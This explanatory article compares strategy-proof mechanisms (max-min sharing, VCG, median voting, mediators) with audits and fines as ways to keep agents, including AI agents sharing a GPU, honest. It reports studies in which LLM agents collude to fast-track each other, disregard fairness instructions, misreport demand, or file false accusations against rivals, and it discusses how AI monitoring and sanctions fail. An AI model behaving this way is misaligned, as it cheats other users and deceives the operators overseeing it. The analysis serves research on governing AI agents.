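# Incentive Compatibility versus Detection and Punishment as Defences against Defection

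## What is the difference between removing the motive to cheat and punishing cheats?

Incentive compatibility and deterrence are two ways to keep the members of an institution honest. Incentive compatibility, in the strict sense, means that the rules leave a member nothing to gain from lying or cheating. Under deterrence, a member could still gain by cheating, but the institution uses checks and penalties to make it not worth the risk. Some auctions are incentive compatible in the strict sense. Income tax relies largely on deterrence, since a taxpayer who hides income and escapes an audit ends up richer. Economists developed the theory of both, and biologists have found counterparts in genomes and insect colonies. Computer scientists have recently begun applying both to AI agents, programs that plan and act on an owner's behalf, because agents with different owners now interact in the same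 markets, platforms and computing systems.

In this field, an *agent* is any member of an institution that chooses its own actions, whether a person, a firm, an AI system or, in biology, an organism or a gene. An agent *defects* when it breaks the institution's rules or lies to the institution to benefit itself in a way that harms others. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns agents' reports and actions into outcomes and payments. The *operator* is the party that runs the mechanism or enforces the rules.

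### Three agents and one processor

Suppose three AI agents with different owners share one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computation, for twelve hours each night. Agent A has two hours of useful work to run, B has five and C has eight, for a total of three hours more than the GPU has available. Each agent's need is part of its *type*, the things it privately knows about itself. The operator knows only what the agents claim about their needs.

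An obvious rule is to divide the night in proportion to the claims. If all three tell the truth, A gets 1.6 hours, B gets 4 and C gets 6.4. If B claims ten hours instead of five, its share rises to 6 hours, though it can use only 5, while A's share falls to 1.2 and C's to 4.8. B gains an hour of work, the other two lose two hours between them, and the processor is idle for one hour.

Some users of shared computers cheat to get a larger share. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a 2011 set of slides by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, describes a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy, say 80 per cent of the time. Users ran empty loops to push the figure up. *Tycoon*, a 2004 paper on markets for computing time, reports a simulation of 100 users who could set the priority of their own tasks. When everyone claimed the highest priority for every task, the system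 coped under moderate load, but once demand saturated it, the value of the completed work fell to zero.

AI agents behave similarly. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put large language model agents in a simulated queue for cheap GPU hours and let them pay a fee to secure a place. Some pairs of agents began fast-tracking each other while the rest waited. Telling agents to behave fairly was often not enough to stop such exploitation when nothing in the environment backed up the instruction.

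### A rule that leaves nothing to gain

The operator of the shared processor could change how it divides the night. Under *max-min sharing*, each agent starts with an equal share of four hours. A needs only two, so the operator splits A's two spare hours equally between B and C, giving them five hours each.

No agent can improve on this by lying. If C claimed twenty hours, it would still get five. If A claimed ten, it would get four but have work for only two. In general, an agent that tells the truth either gets all the time it needs, so more would be useless to it, or gets the same share as every other agent whose claim cannot be met in full, and claiming more does not increase that share. Claiming too little can only lose hours. This holds whatever the other agents claim, so honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the others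 do. A mechanism in which honesty is dominant for every agent is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible*, or *strategy-proof*.

Payments can also remove the motive to cheat. In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026), AI agents that share computing capacity each pay the cost that their presence imposes on the others. This scheme belongs to the same family as the second-price auction. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) covers agents that report how long a job will run and how much capacity it needs. An agent that understates either figure pays for a slot in which its job cannot finish.

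Whether an agent has "nothing to gain" from lying depends on what it cares about. *Credit Fairness* (2026), a study of shared resource pools, states the usual assumption that an agent values each unit up to its true demand and places no value on any unit beyond that. If A could sell its two spare hours, or if A's owner profited whenever B and C fell behind, A would have a reason to claim ten hours even under max-min sharing. *Credit Fairness* also separates mechanisms in which an agent can never gain by misreporting from a weaker class in which it cannot gain within the current round. Under the weaker property, an agent can still lie tonight to do better tomorrow. In *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025), agents do that by inflating or withholding demand to shift the prices that the mechanism will set later.

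The operator has to deal with hidden behaviour as well as misreported needs. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) borrows from economics the distinction between hidden information, such as an agent's true need, and hidden action, such as how it behaves once it has the job. Rules can sometimes remove the motive to cheat through hidden action too. In the paper's example, a mine owner cannot see how hard a worker digs, but a large enough bonus for finding gold makes hard work the worker's best choice.

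### Audits, fines and the deterrence condition

The operator could instead keep the proportional rule and try to catch and punish agents that cheat. An *audit* is a check of whether an agent's report or action was honest, and it takes resources to carry out. Here, the operator might compare the hours an agent claimed with the work it had waiting. A *sanction* is a loss imposed on an agent found to have defected, such as a fine, suspension or removal.

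Let p be the chance that an audit catches a false claim, F the sanction and g the gain from defecting. By the convention used from here on, a caught agent keeps g and pays F. On average a lie then brings in g − pF, and honesty is at least as good when

pF ≥ g.

This is the *deterrence condition*. It assumes an agent that cares only about its average result, and so neither seeks nor avoids risk.

Suppose an hour of useful computing is worth $20. B's false claim gains it one hour, so g is $20. If the operator audits one claim in ten and an audit always exposes a lie, a fine of $150 costs B $15 on average, and lying still earns B an average of $5 a night. To deter B, the fine has to reach $200, or $180 if the operator also takes back the value of the stolen hour. C can gain more than B by lying. If C claims fourteen hours, it can get all eight that it needs, which is 1.6 more than it would get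 by being honest and is worth an extra $32. To deter C as well, the fine must be $320.

With a fine of $320, no agent gains by lying as long as the other two are honest. Honesty is then a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that each agent's strategy is a best reply to the strategies the others are using. This is a weaker property than dominance. If C claims twenty-eight hours anyway, B's honest claim of five brings only 1.7 hours, whereas a claim of thirty would bring enough for all its work. Lying is then worth about $66 to B, against an expected fine of $32, so C's defection gives B a reason to defect too. A fine of $1,600 would remove that reason, because no agent can ever gain more than $160, the value of C's full eight hours of work.

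### Two meanings of "incentive compatible"

With a fine of that size and audits that work as described, honesty is every agent's best choice whatever the others do. An economist could fairly call the whole arrangement incentive compatible, because the term in its broad sense applies to any set of rules, including audits and fines, under which honesty is the best reply.

The broad sense is common in work on AI agents, and it blurs the comparison. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose to govern groups of AI agents through published rules, monitoring and sanctions. They call this mechanism design and say it makes compliance "each agent's dominant strategy". In their model, an agent's payoff is its ordinary payoff minus a sanction S, and they show that if S exceeds the largest gain from deviating, no agent profits by deviating alone. The proof holds the other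 agents' behaviour fixed at the socially best choice, so it establishes a Nash equilibrium, as they also conclude. It also assumes that the sanction is certain. If monitoring catches only one violation in ten, S has to be ten times as large. The proposal is therefore a deterrence scheme that depends on its monitoring.

The two strategies differ in whether honesty remains the best choice when nobody is caught and no threat is carried out. If the audit budget runs out and all three agents know it, nothing changes under max-min sharing, because no agent's honesty depended on audits. Under the proportional rule, however, B can then collect its extra $20 of computing every night at no risk.

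Payments of the kind in *Agentic Service Markets* pass this test, even though they cost agents money. An agent pays because its job takes capacity from others, and it pays the same whether it made its report out of honesty or calculation. The operator therefore never has to find out who lied, as it would before imposing a fine.

### Blocking the act

*Prevention* means making a defecting action impossible to carry out, whatever the agent wants. The operator of the shared processor could program it to stop every agent's jobs after four hours. Similarly, *Agent Contracts* (2026) gives each AI agent a fixed resource budget and automatically shuts down any agent that exceeds that budget.

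Computer scientists who study *normative multi-agent systems*, in which explicit rules govern many interacting programs, call prevention *regimentation* and detection followed by a sanction *enforcement*. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes regimentation as closing off some of the paths a system could take, which reduces the agents' autonomy. Regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible, according to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015). *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that a block leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as a driver who has to speed in an emergency. The four-hour limit has the same fault, because it cuts C off with half its work undone even on a night when A has left two hours unused. The limit also cannot stop an agent from lying about its need, since the machine cannot distinguish a false claim from a true one.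 It can only cap how much the agent gets by lying.

Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, describes an office building that uses both regimentation, which blocks breaches in advance, and enforcement, which penalises them afterwards. Software agents negotiate over cooling on a summer afternoon, and one proposes to let the building warm up in return for a payment from the electricity grid. The control system predicts 27.5°C on the top floor, adds a 1.2-degree margin for error and refuses the command because the total exceeds a fixed ceiling of 28°C. A fine would have put a price on overheating the occupants, whereas the refusal prevents it, as far as the temperature model can be trusted. The building uses enforcement for carbon emissions because one afternoon's emissions are small and hard to forecast. The operator settles them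 later against meter readings and penalises persistent offenders. Ghoroghi chooses between the two methods by how much harm a breach would do and how reliably the system can recognise one beforehand.

Writers on AI agents often classify prevention as incentive design. One reason is formal: a mechanism, as Rauba and colleagues define it, consists of a rule that determines which outcomes can happen and a rule that assigns payments and penalties, so a restriction on outcomes counts as mechanism design by definition. The results can also look alike, because violations disappear and nobody is punished under either a good block or a strategy-proof rule. Researchers who only count violations cannot tell which of the two they have tested.

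But blocking a form of cheating doesn't remove the motive, so agents look for ways around the block. Ghodsi and colleagues give the example of a cloud provider that set separate quotas for the two stages of a data-processing job, "map" and "reduce". Users who found the map quota too low ran their map work in the slots meant for reduce. Ghoroghi sees a similar danger in the office building, where each approved command uses up some of the shared safety margin, giving agents a reason to rush in before others do.

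### Cost, fragility and information

The choice between preventing acts and punishing them is much older in legal scholarship. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, argues that it depends on what the state knows, how well sanctions work and what each method costs to run. A fence around a reservoir is cheaper than guards who try to catch polluters, but putting a police officer in every car would be far too expensive as a way to stop bad driving. These factors can be adapted to compare incentive compatibility with deterrence by cost, fragility and the information the designer needs.

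Max-min sharing needs no paid auditors, but the work done may be worth less, because B and C get five hours each even if C's work is worth ten times as much as B's.

Removing the motive to cheat works only while the assumptions behind it hold. Ghodsi and colleagues extended max-min sharing to several resources, such as processors and memory, and presented the result as strategy-proof. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) points out that the proof treats resources as infinitely divisible. Real schedulers allocate whole tasks, where a user can gain by bundling several tasks into one inflated demand. Punishment can fail too. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let AI agents report one another for breaking rules and removed any agent that was reported. Agents with a tendency to misbehave filed false reports against their competitors, and in two of three simulated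 settings honest agents disappeared nearly as fast as dishonest ones. Suspension is also impossible once an offender no longer exists, and *Agent Contracts* observes that many AI agents exist for only a single task.

The operator who uses max-min sharing does not need to know how much work any agent has, but must be right that spare hours are worthless to agents. The operator who relies on fines must accurately estimate the most that any agent could gain by lying and how often audits catch a lie. Overestimating how often audits catch lies can make the fine too small to deter them. If audits catch one false claim in twenty instead of one in ten, the $320 fine that was just enough to deter C costs it $16 on average, half of what it gains by lying.

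## How can rules make honesty the best move whatever others do?

Max-min sharing makes honesty a dominant strategy because extra hours are worthless to an agent that has finished its work. This approach fails when several agents want one indivisible thing. The operator then has to learn who values it most, and each agent has a reason to exaggerate. Economists solved this by charging the winner a price that doesn't depend on its own report.

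### The second-price auction

Suppose the operator has one uninterrupted slot on the processor to give out. The slot is worth $10 to A, $7 to B and $4 to C, and each agent knows only its own figure. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, starts with two obvious rules that fail. If the slot goes free to the agent that names the highest value, every agent names an enormous one. If the winner pays its own bid, A gains nothing by bidding $10, because that is all the slot is worth to it. A would do better to bid just over $7, but it has to guess B's value.

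In 1961 William Vickrey, an economist at Columbia University, proposed an auction rule that makes it unnecessary to guess what others will bid. Agents submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The idea later inspired auctions in e-commerce, according to Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize*.

When all three agents bid honestly, A wins, pays $7 and gains $3. Any other bid above $7 would win A the slot at the same price, and any bid below $7 would lose A the slot and the $3 gain. B loses the auction and gains nothing, and any other bid below $10 would have the same result. If B bids more than $10, it wins but pays $10 for a slot worth $7 to B, a loss of $3. C would lose $6 by outbidding A.

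The proof holds for any numbers, whether or not the other agents are honest. Suppose an agent values the slot at v and the highest bid from anyone else is p. The agent gains v − p if it wins and nothing if it loses, and its bid affects only whether it wins. It therefore wants to win when v is above p and lose when v is below p. Bidding exactly v achieves this for every p, so honesty is dominant. An agent that bids less than v misses a profitable win whenever p falls between its bid and v, and one that bids more makes a loss whenever p falls between v and its bid.

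Charging the winner the third-highest bid instead of the second-highest would give B a reason to lie. B could bid $11, beat A and pay C's $4 for a slot worth $7. Nisan proves that when each agent either wins or loses and losers pay nothing, honesty is the best move whatever others do only if two conditions hold. The winner must pay its *critical value*, the lowest bid that would still have won, and raising a bid must never turn a win into a loss. A's critical value is $7, because below that B would have won.

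### Charging agents for the loss they cause

The $7 that A pays also equals the loss A causes the others, because without A, B would have had the slot and got $7 of use from it. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 extended this way of charging to many kinds of joint decision, including those about shared goods. Their result was a surprise, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), which explains the work behind that year's Nobel prize in economics. Economists had generally believed that a group could not fund shared goods at an efficient level, because people would hide what the goods were worth to them. Paul Samuelson wrote in 1954 that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals".

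Economists call the general scheme the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism*. Each agent i reports a value vᵢ(b) for every option b. The operator adds up the reports and picks the option with the highest total, here called a. Let W₋ᵢ(b) stand for the total value that all agents except i report for option b. Agent i then pays

pᵢ = max_b W₋ᵢ(b) − W₋ᵢ(a).

The first term is the most the other agents could have got if the operator had ignored agent i. The second is what they get from the option the operator picked. The difference is the loss that agent i's presence causes them.

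Suppose the three agents have to choose between two upgrades to their shared machine, project X and project Y. X is worth 8 to A and nothing to B or C. Y is worth 5 to B, 2 to C and nothing to A. The total is 8 for X and 7 for Y, so the operator picks X.

| Agent | Most the others could get without it | What the others get from X | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 (from Y) | 0 | 7 |
| B | 8 (from X) | 8 | 0 |
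| C | 8 (from X) | 8 | 0 |

A pays 7 for a project worth 8 to it, so it gains 1. If A reported less than 7, Y would win and A would lose that gain. B could get Y only by claiming more than 6, and would then owe 6 for a project worth 5 to it. B would owe 6 because switching to Y would cost A 8 and bring C only 2. C would have to claim more than 3, and would then owe 3 for a project worth 2 to it. B and C could both gain by exaggerating together, since the mechanism protects only against agents that lie alone.

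The proof takes one line of algebra. Agent i ends up with its true value for the chosen option minus its payment, which is

[vᵢ(a) + W₋ᵢ(a)] − max_b W₋ᵢ(b).

Agent i's report cannot change the last term. The part in brackets is the total value of the chosen option to everyone, counting agent i's true value. An honest report makes the operator maximise that total, so agent i cannot do better by lying. If other agents have lied, their false figures go into W₋ᵢ, and the argument still holds.

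This proof assumes that each agent's gain is its value in money minus what it pays, so that a dollar matters equally to everyone in every outcome. It also assumes that the operator finds the option with the highest total. Nisan points out that in many applications this is a very hard computing problem, for which practical programs find only approximate answers. When the operator's program picks an option below the highest total, an agent may gain by sending a false report that leads the program to a better one.

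Honesty would still be dominant if the first term in Clarke's formula were replaced by any other amount that does not depend on agent i's own report. Without that term, the operator would have to pay B and C 8 each, whereas under Clarke's version it never pays anyone. As long as no agent puts a negative value on any option, honest agents never end up worse off than if they had received and paid nothing. Nisan also proves that, under mild conditions on the values agents might have, VCG payments are the only ones that make honesty dominant when the operator always chooses the option with the highest total value.

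The operator also has to be careful about how it uses the payments it collects. If it divided A's payment of 7 equally among the three agents, B would receive about 2.33. B could then gain by claiming that Y is worth 5.9 to it instead of 5. X would still win, but A's payment would rise to 7.9 and B's share to about 2.63. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that sharing out the surplus in this way destroys the incentive to tell the truth.

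VCG payments also work when the operator is buying. In one of Nisan's examples, a message has to cross a network where every link has a different owner, and only the owner knows what it costs to carry the message. Suppose the cheapest route uses two links that cost $3 and $2, and the only other route costs $9. The owner of the $3 link receives $7, because the others would bear a cost of $9 without that link and bear only $2 with it. By the same reasoning, the owner of the $2 link receives $6. Neither can get more by overstating its cost, because a moderate exaggeration leaves its payment unchanged and a large one loses it the job. However, to get honest reports the operator pays $13 for a route that costs $5 to run, which is more than the $9 cost of the other route.

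### The revelation principle

Because of the *revelation principle*, a designer doesn't need to search through all the other possible procedures, such as haggling, rising prices or several rounds of offers. Under this principle, any outcome agents reach in equilibrium under some mechanism can also arise in equilibrium under a *direct mechanism*, in which agents report their types and have no reason to lie. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973. Roger Myerson later developed the most general one, which also covers hidden actions and mechanisms with several stages.

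The proof constructs a mechanism that applies the agents' equilibrium strategies for them. Take an auction in which the winner pays its own bid, with three bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $12. In equilibrium each bids two-thirds of its value, so an agent with a value of $9 bids $6. Suppose the operator instead asks each agent for its value and bids two-thirds of that figure on its behalf. An agent that reports $9 still gets a bid of $6. Reporting $7.50 would produce a bid of $5, but the agent cannot gain from that, because $6 was already its best reply to the other bidders' strategies in the original auction.

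The same argument works for any mechanism. Let m(t) be the message that an agent of type t sends in the equilibrium of the original mechanism. In the direct mechanism, each agent reports a type, and the mechanism automatically sends m(t) for an agent who reports t. If an agent of type t reports t′ instead, the effect is the same as sending m(t′) in the original mechanism, where the agent preferred to send m(t).

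Whether honesty is the best move whatever others do depends on the original equilibrium. If the agents' original strategies were dominant, honesty is dominant in the direct mechanism. But bidding two-thirds of one's value is best only on average, given what a bidder expects of the others, so honest reporting is also best only on average. Economists call this weaker property *Bayesian incentive compatibility*. An agent that learned that nobody else would bid more than $2 would do best to report a value just over $3. The form also leaves the winner no better off, because it only calculates the bid. An agent with a value of $9 still pays $6 if it wins.

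The principle is most useful for proving what a designer can and cannot achieve. If no honest direct mechanism reaches some goal in equilibrium, no other mechanism does either. But the principle does not guarantee that honesty is the only equilibrium, and even the second-price auction has others. Suppose B bids $12 while A and C bid nothing. B gets the slot for free, and A cannot gain by changing its bid, because it would have to pay $12 for something worth $10. No agent can do better by changing its bid alone, yet the slot has gone to the wrong one. The honest equilibrium is more plausible, because A takes no risk by bidding $10 and would gain if B's bid turned out to be below that. Weaker forms of incentive compatibility do not always give such a reason to expect the honest equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of the double auction, in which a buyer and a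 seller each name a price. It has infinitely many equilibria, and the gains from trade in them range from the most that any mechanism could achieve down to zero. In 1977 Eric Maskin worked out general conditions under which a designer can ensure that every equilibrium is a good one.

A direct mechanism may also be impractical. Economists use direct mechanisms as a mathematical tool, not as descriptions of real institutions. If 20 different machines are for sale and agents care which ones they get together, a full report has to value each of the 1,048,575 possible bundles. Nisan notes that using several rounds can greatly reduce how much agents have to communicate and compute. Even for a single item, a price that rises until only one bidder remains requires less disclosure. The price stops at $7, when B drops out, so A never has to reveal that it would have paid $10. Such an auction also makes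 it easier for bidders to see that honesty is their best move. The form in the earlier example has a further weakness, because the operator has to know the agents' strategies to imitate them. Two-thirds is the right fraction only for three bidders with evenly spread values.

### Honest rules without money

Payment is not always possible, because law and ethics forbid it for some things, such as organs for transplant, and software agents may have no means of paying. If there are only two options, a simple majority vote makes honesty dominant without payment, since voting for the option an agent likes less can only help that option win. With three or more options, impossibility theorems exclude nearly every deterministic rule if agents may have any preferences. Fotakis, in *Mechanism Design without Money*, lists randomisation and restrictions on agents' preferences among the ways around these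 theorems.

The simplest random rule is a lottery whose outcome doesn't depend on what agents say. If the operator draws lots for the processor slot, no agent can gain by lying about what the slot is worth to it. But the lottery is wasteful, because C is as likely to win as A. The slot produces $7 of value on average, compared with $10 when it always goes to A.

Another random rule makes some use of reports, in that the operator draws one agent at random and adopts the option that agent named as its favourite. An agent's report counts only if the operator draws that agent, and in that case the agent wants to have named its true favourite. Nisan distinguishes random mechanisms in which honesty is best for every possible draw from those in which it is best only on average. This rule is of the first, stronger kind, so even an agent that could predict the draw would have no reason to lie. Under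 the weaker kind, an agent that could predict the draw or that dislikes risk might lie.

When there are several items to hand out, agents can take turns in an order the operator fixes beforehand. An agent's report can't affect which items are left when its turn comes, and it receives whichever of those it ranked highest, so honesty is dominant. But agents that choose early can leave later ones much worse off. Suppose A values a night slot at $5 and an evening slot at $4, while B values them at $9 and $1. If A goes first, it takes the night slot, and the total value is $6. The opposite allocation would have produced $13.

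A better rule exists when the options lie along a line and every agent has *single-peaked preferences*, meaning that each agent has one favourite point and likes an option less the further it lies from that point in either direction. Suppose three agents must agree on an office temperature, and their favourites are 20°C, 22°C and 26°C. If the operator averages these, the result is about 22.7°C, but the agent that wants 26°C can get it by claiming to want 36°C.

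If the operator takes the median, the middle of the three claims, the result is 22°C and no agent gains by exaggerating. The agent that wants 26°C can change the result only by claiming less than 22°C, which makes the office even colder. Similarly, the agent that wants 20°C can only make the office warmer, and the agent that wants 22°C already has it. The same reasoning holds for any odd number of agents, whatever the others claim.

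The median rule fails if preferences have more than one peak. The third agent might run equipment that works best at 26°C, fairly well at 20°C and badly at 22°C. An honest claim of 26°C would set the temperature at 22°C, the worst of the three for that agent, whereas a false claim of 18°C would lower the median to 20°C. The rule also ignores how strongly agents feel, so two that barely care about the temperature can outvote one that cares a great deal.

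### From reports to actions

These rules all deal with what agents report, but an institution also has to deal with what its members do. A third party that agents trust can sometimes change which action is best for them just by promising payments. Tennenholtz gives an example in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*. Two agents each choose between a fast machine and a slow one. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast machine to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself. If both choose the same machine, each gets half as much. The third party promises the first agent an extra 10 if both choose the fast machine, and the second agent an extra 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast machine is now dominant for the first agent, which gets 13 rather than 4 if the second agent chooses fast, and 6 rather than 2 if the second chooses slow. The slow machine is dominant for the second agent, which gets 4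 rather than 3 if the first agent chooses fast, and 12 rather than 6 if the first chooses slow. The agents therefore choose different machines, and the third party pays nothing.

Free promises of this kind can lead agents only to an outcome that is already a Nash equilibrium, so they cannot produce cooperation in the *prisoner's dilemma*, where two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a version in which each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, an agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so defecting is the dominant strategy, even though both would be better off if both cooperated.

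A *mediator* can change this. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable party that agents can let play for them, following a rule fixed in advance. It cannot control agents that prefer to act for themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can announce that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and will defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Each agent can now cooperate, defect or delegate. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

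| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent delegates, delegating pays 2, defecting pays 1 and cooperating directly pays 0. If the other agent cooperates or defects directly, delegating pays the same as defecting, because the mediator defects. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better, and it always beats cooperating directly. Game theorists call such a strategy *weakly dominant*. When both agents delegate, both cooperate.

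Delegating is only weakly dominant, because an agent that is certain the other will defect gets 1 whether it delegates or not. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection therefore remains an equilibrium even with a mediator. As in the second-price auction, an agent loses nothing by leaving that equilibrium, but it has no incentive to leave either.

In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), choosing to delegate to a mediator is like reporting honestly in an auction. An agent cannot pretend to delegate and then do something else, so it can "misreport" only by refusing. Ivanov and colleagues trained mediators by trial and error alongside the agents. When they trained a mediator only to maximise the agents' total payoff, some agents refused to delegate, sometimes because that goal conflicted with their own interests and sometimes because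 they could profit by exploiting agents that had delegated. Adding constraints that made delegation worthwhile for each agent addressed the problem.

The mediator's rule contains a threat. An agent that defects against an unconditional cooperator gets 3, but against an agent that has delegated it gets only 1. In terms of the deterrence condition, the gain from defecting is g = 3 − 2 = 1 and the sanction is F = 3 − 1 = 2. The chance of being caught is p = 1, because the mediator can identify who has delegated without an audit. The delegating agent loses nothing by carrying out the threat, since defecting is its best reply to a defector.

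In other games, carrying out the threat can also hurt the agents that delegated. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes agents choosing among restaurants that can become crowded. To punish an agent that did not delegate, a mediator sends everyone else to that agent's restaurant, which leaves them worse off too. The paper instead proposes a mediator that sends an agent to a restaurant with spare room and leaves no delegating agent worse off.

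The dominance argument also depends on the mediator always following its rule. Suppose it mistakenly cooperates for a lone delegating agent one time in ten. Delegating against a defector then brings 0.9 on average, compared with 1 from defecting, so delegating is no longer dominant. Both agents delegating is still an equilibrium, because against a delegating agent, delegating brings 2 and defecting brings 1.2 on average. If the mistake happens more than half the time, this is no longer an equilibrium. A corrupt mediator could do more harm than an unreliable one. When both agents delegate, it could cooperate for one and defect for the other, leaving the first with 0, when defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1.

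## When can honesty not be made the best move?

Each rule described so far makes honesty the best move only in a favourable setting, such as one with single-peaked preferences or agents that have no use for spare hours. Economists have proved that outside such settings, making honesty the best move often conflicts with an institution's other goals, such as a balanced budget or voluntary membership.

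### Choosing among three or more options

Suppose A, B and C must choose one of three projects without using payments, and they rank the projects as follows.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y | Z |
| B | Y | Z | X |
| C | Z | X | Y |

No rule under which a project wins if two of the three agents put it first is strategy-proof. Here no project has two first places, so the rule needs some way to break the deadlock. If it picks X, B gets its last choice and can do better by claiming that Z is its favourite, because Z then has two first places. If it picks Y, C can gain by claiming to favour X, and if it picks Z, A can gain by claiming to favour Y.

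Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a much more general result. They assumed that the rule involves no chance, that at least three options can win and that agents may rank the options in any order. Under these assumptions, the only strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship, in which one agent's favourite always wins.

The theorem holds because strategy-proofness tightly restricts how a rule can respond to changes in reports. If X wins and one agent then changes its report without moving any option from below X to above it, X must still win. Suppose Y won instead. If the old ranking put Y above X, an agent whose true ranking was the old one would gain by reporting the new one. If the old ranking put X above Y, so does the new one, and an agent whose true ranking was the new one would gain by reporting the old one. The rest of the proof shows that with three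 or more options, a rule this restricted must always choose the same agent's favourite.

Randomness adds few rules that make honesty the best move. Gibbard showed in 1977 that if a random rule is strategy-proof and never picks an option that every agent likes less than some other, it amounts to picking a dictator at random. Payments make more such rules possible because they restrict preferences. Whichever option wins, every agent would rather pay less.

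### Budgets that do not balance

The operator of a VCG mechanism cannot simply share out the money it collects. A theorem by the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont shows that no other formula solves this problem in general.

To see why, suppose two agents, A and B, must decide whether to run a joint project that costs nothing to run but may help or harm either of them. The project is worth a to A and b to B, and the operator runs it whenever a + b is above zero. If the agents' values can lie anywhere in a wide range, only VCG payments make honesty dominant. Under these, A pays an amount h_A(b) that depends only on B's report, and receives b if the project runs. Likewise, B pays h_B(a) and receives a if the project runs. The operator breaks even only if h_A(b) + h_B(a) equals a + b when the project runs and zero when it does not.

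Now consider the cases in which each agent's value is either 2 or −3. The project runs only if both values are 2. To break even in all four cases, the operator needs

h_A(2) + h_B(2) = 4

h_A(−3) + h_B(−3) = 0

h_A(2) + h_B(−3) = 0

h_A(−3) + h_B(2) = 0.

The top two lines add up to 4 and the bottom two add up to 0, but each pair contains the same four amounts, so no choice of amounts can satisfy all four lines.

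The operator can often return part of the surplus, as long as no agent's refund depends on its own report. In the slot auction, where A, B and C bid $10, $7 and $4, it could refund each agent a third of the lower of the other two bids. A and B would get about $1.33 each and C about $2.33. These refunds return $5 of the $7 that A paid, and the other $2 has to leave the group.

The budget can balance if honesty only has to be the best reply on average. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed payments that give each agent the expected benefit of its report to the others. The others fund this payment, and because their reports do not affect its size, they have no new reason to lie. But Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) point out in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that an agent that already knows its own preferences may expect to lose by taking part.

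### Voluntary trade between two agents

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism for trade between a buyer and a seller can both make honesty an equilibrium and ensure that the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, unless an outsider puts in money. They assume that each agent knows its own value for the item but has only a probability distribution for the other's. The two values are independent, any value within each agent's range is possible, and the ranges overlap. Either agent can walk away after learning its own value. The result holds even for Bayesian incentive compatibility, so the stricter requirement that honesty be a dominant strategy cannot help.

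Suppose A owns a processor slot that B might buy, and each agent's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $12. If the slot is worth $4 to A and $9 to B, trade creates a gain of $5. Under VCG, B would pay $4, which is A's loss, and A would receive $9, which is B's benefit. Each agent gains $5 and has no reason to lie, but trade creates only $5 in total, so the operator must supply the other $5. Averaged over all possible values, both the gain from trade and the operator's shortfall are $2, and no efficient, voluntary mechanism can make honesty the best move with a smaller average subsidy.

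Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. In this example, the best possible mechanism trades only when B's value exceeds A's by at least $3. The double auction does this in one of its equilibria if the sale price is midway between A's asking price and B's offer. In that equilibrium, A asks for two-thirds of its value plus $3, and B offers two-thirds of its value plus $1. If the slot is worth $6 to A and $8 to B, A asks for $7, B offers about $6.33, and they miss a gain of $2. Trade happens in 28 per cent of cases instead of 50 per cent, but the missed trades are the least valuable, so the average gain falls only from $2 to about $1.69.

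The theorem depends on its assumptions about values. If A's value can only be $1 or $4 and B's can only be $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 brings about every worthwhile trade, and neither agent has a reason to lie.

### Work that nobody can observe

Hidden action is a different kind of limit. An operator can reward only what it observes, so two actions that leave the same evidence earn the same reward, and a self-interested agent chooses the easier one.

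Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studies groups whose members' separate efforts produce a single result. Suppose agents A, B and C share a job. Each agent that works adds $12 to the job's value and uses $6 of its own computing time, and the operator sees only the total value. If the agents split the proceeds equally, working brings an agent $4 and costs it $6, so all three shirk, though each would be $6 better off if they all worked.

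*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) explains why no other way of dividing the proceeds would make all three agents work. When one agent shirks, the job loses $12 of value. To deter shirking, the shirker's pay has to fall by at least $6. But nobody knows who shirked, so all three agents' pay has to fall by that much. Total pay would then fall by at least $18, although the proceeds have fallen by only $12.

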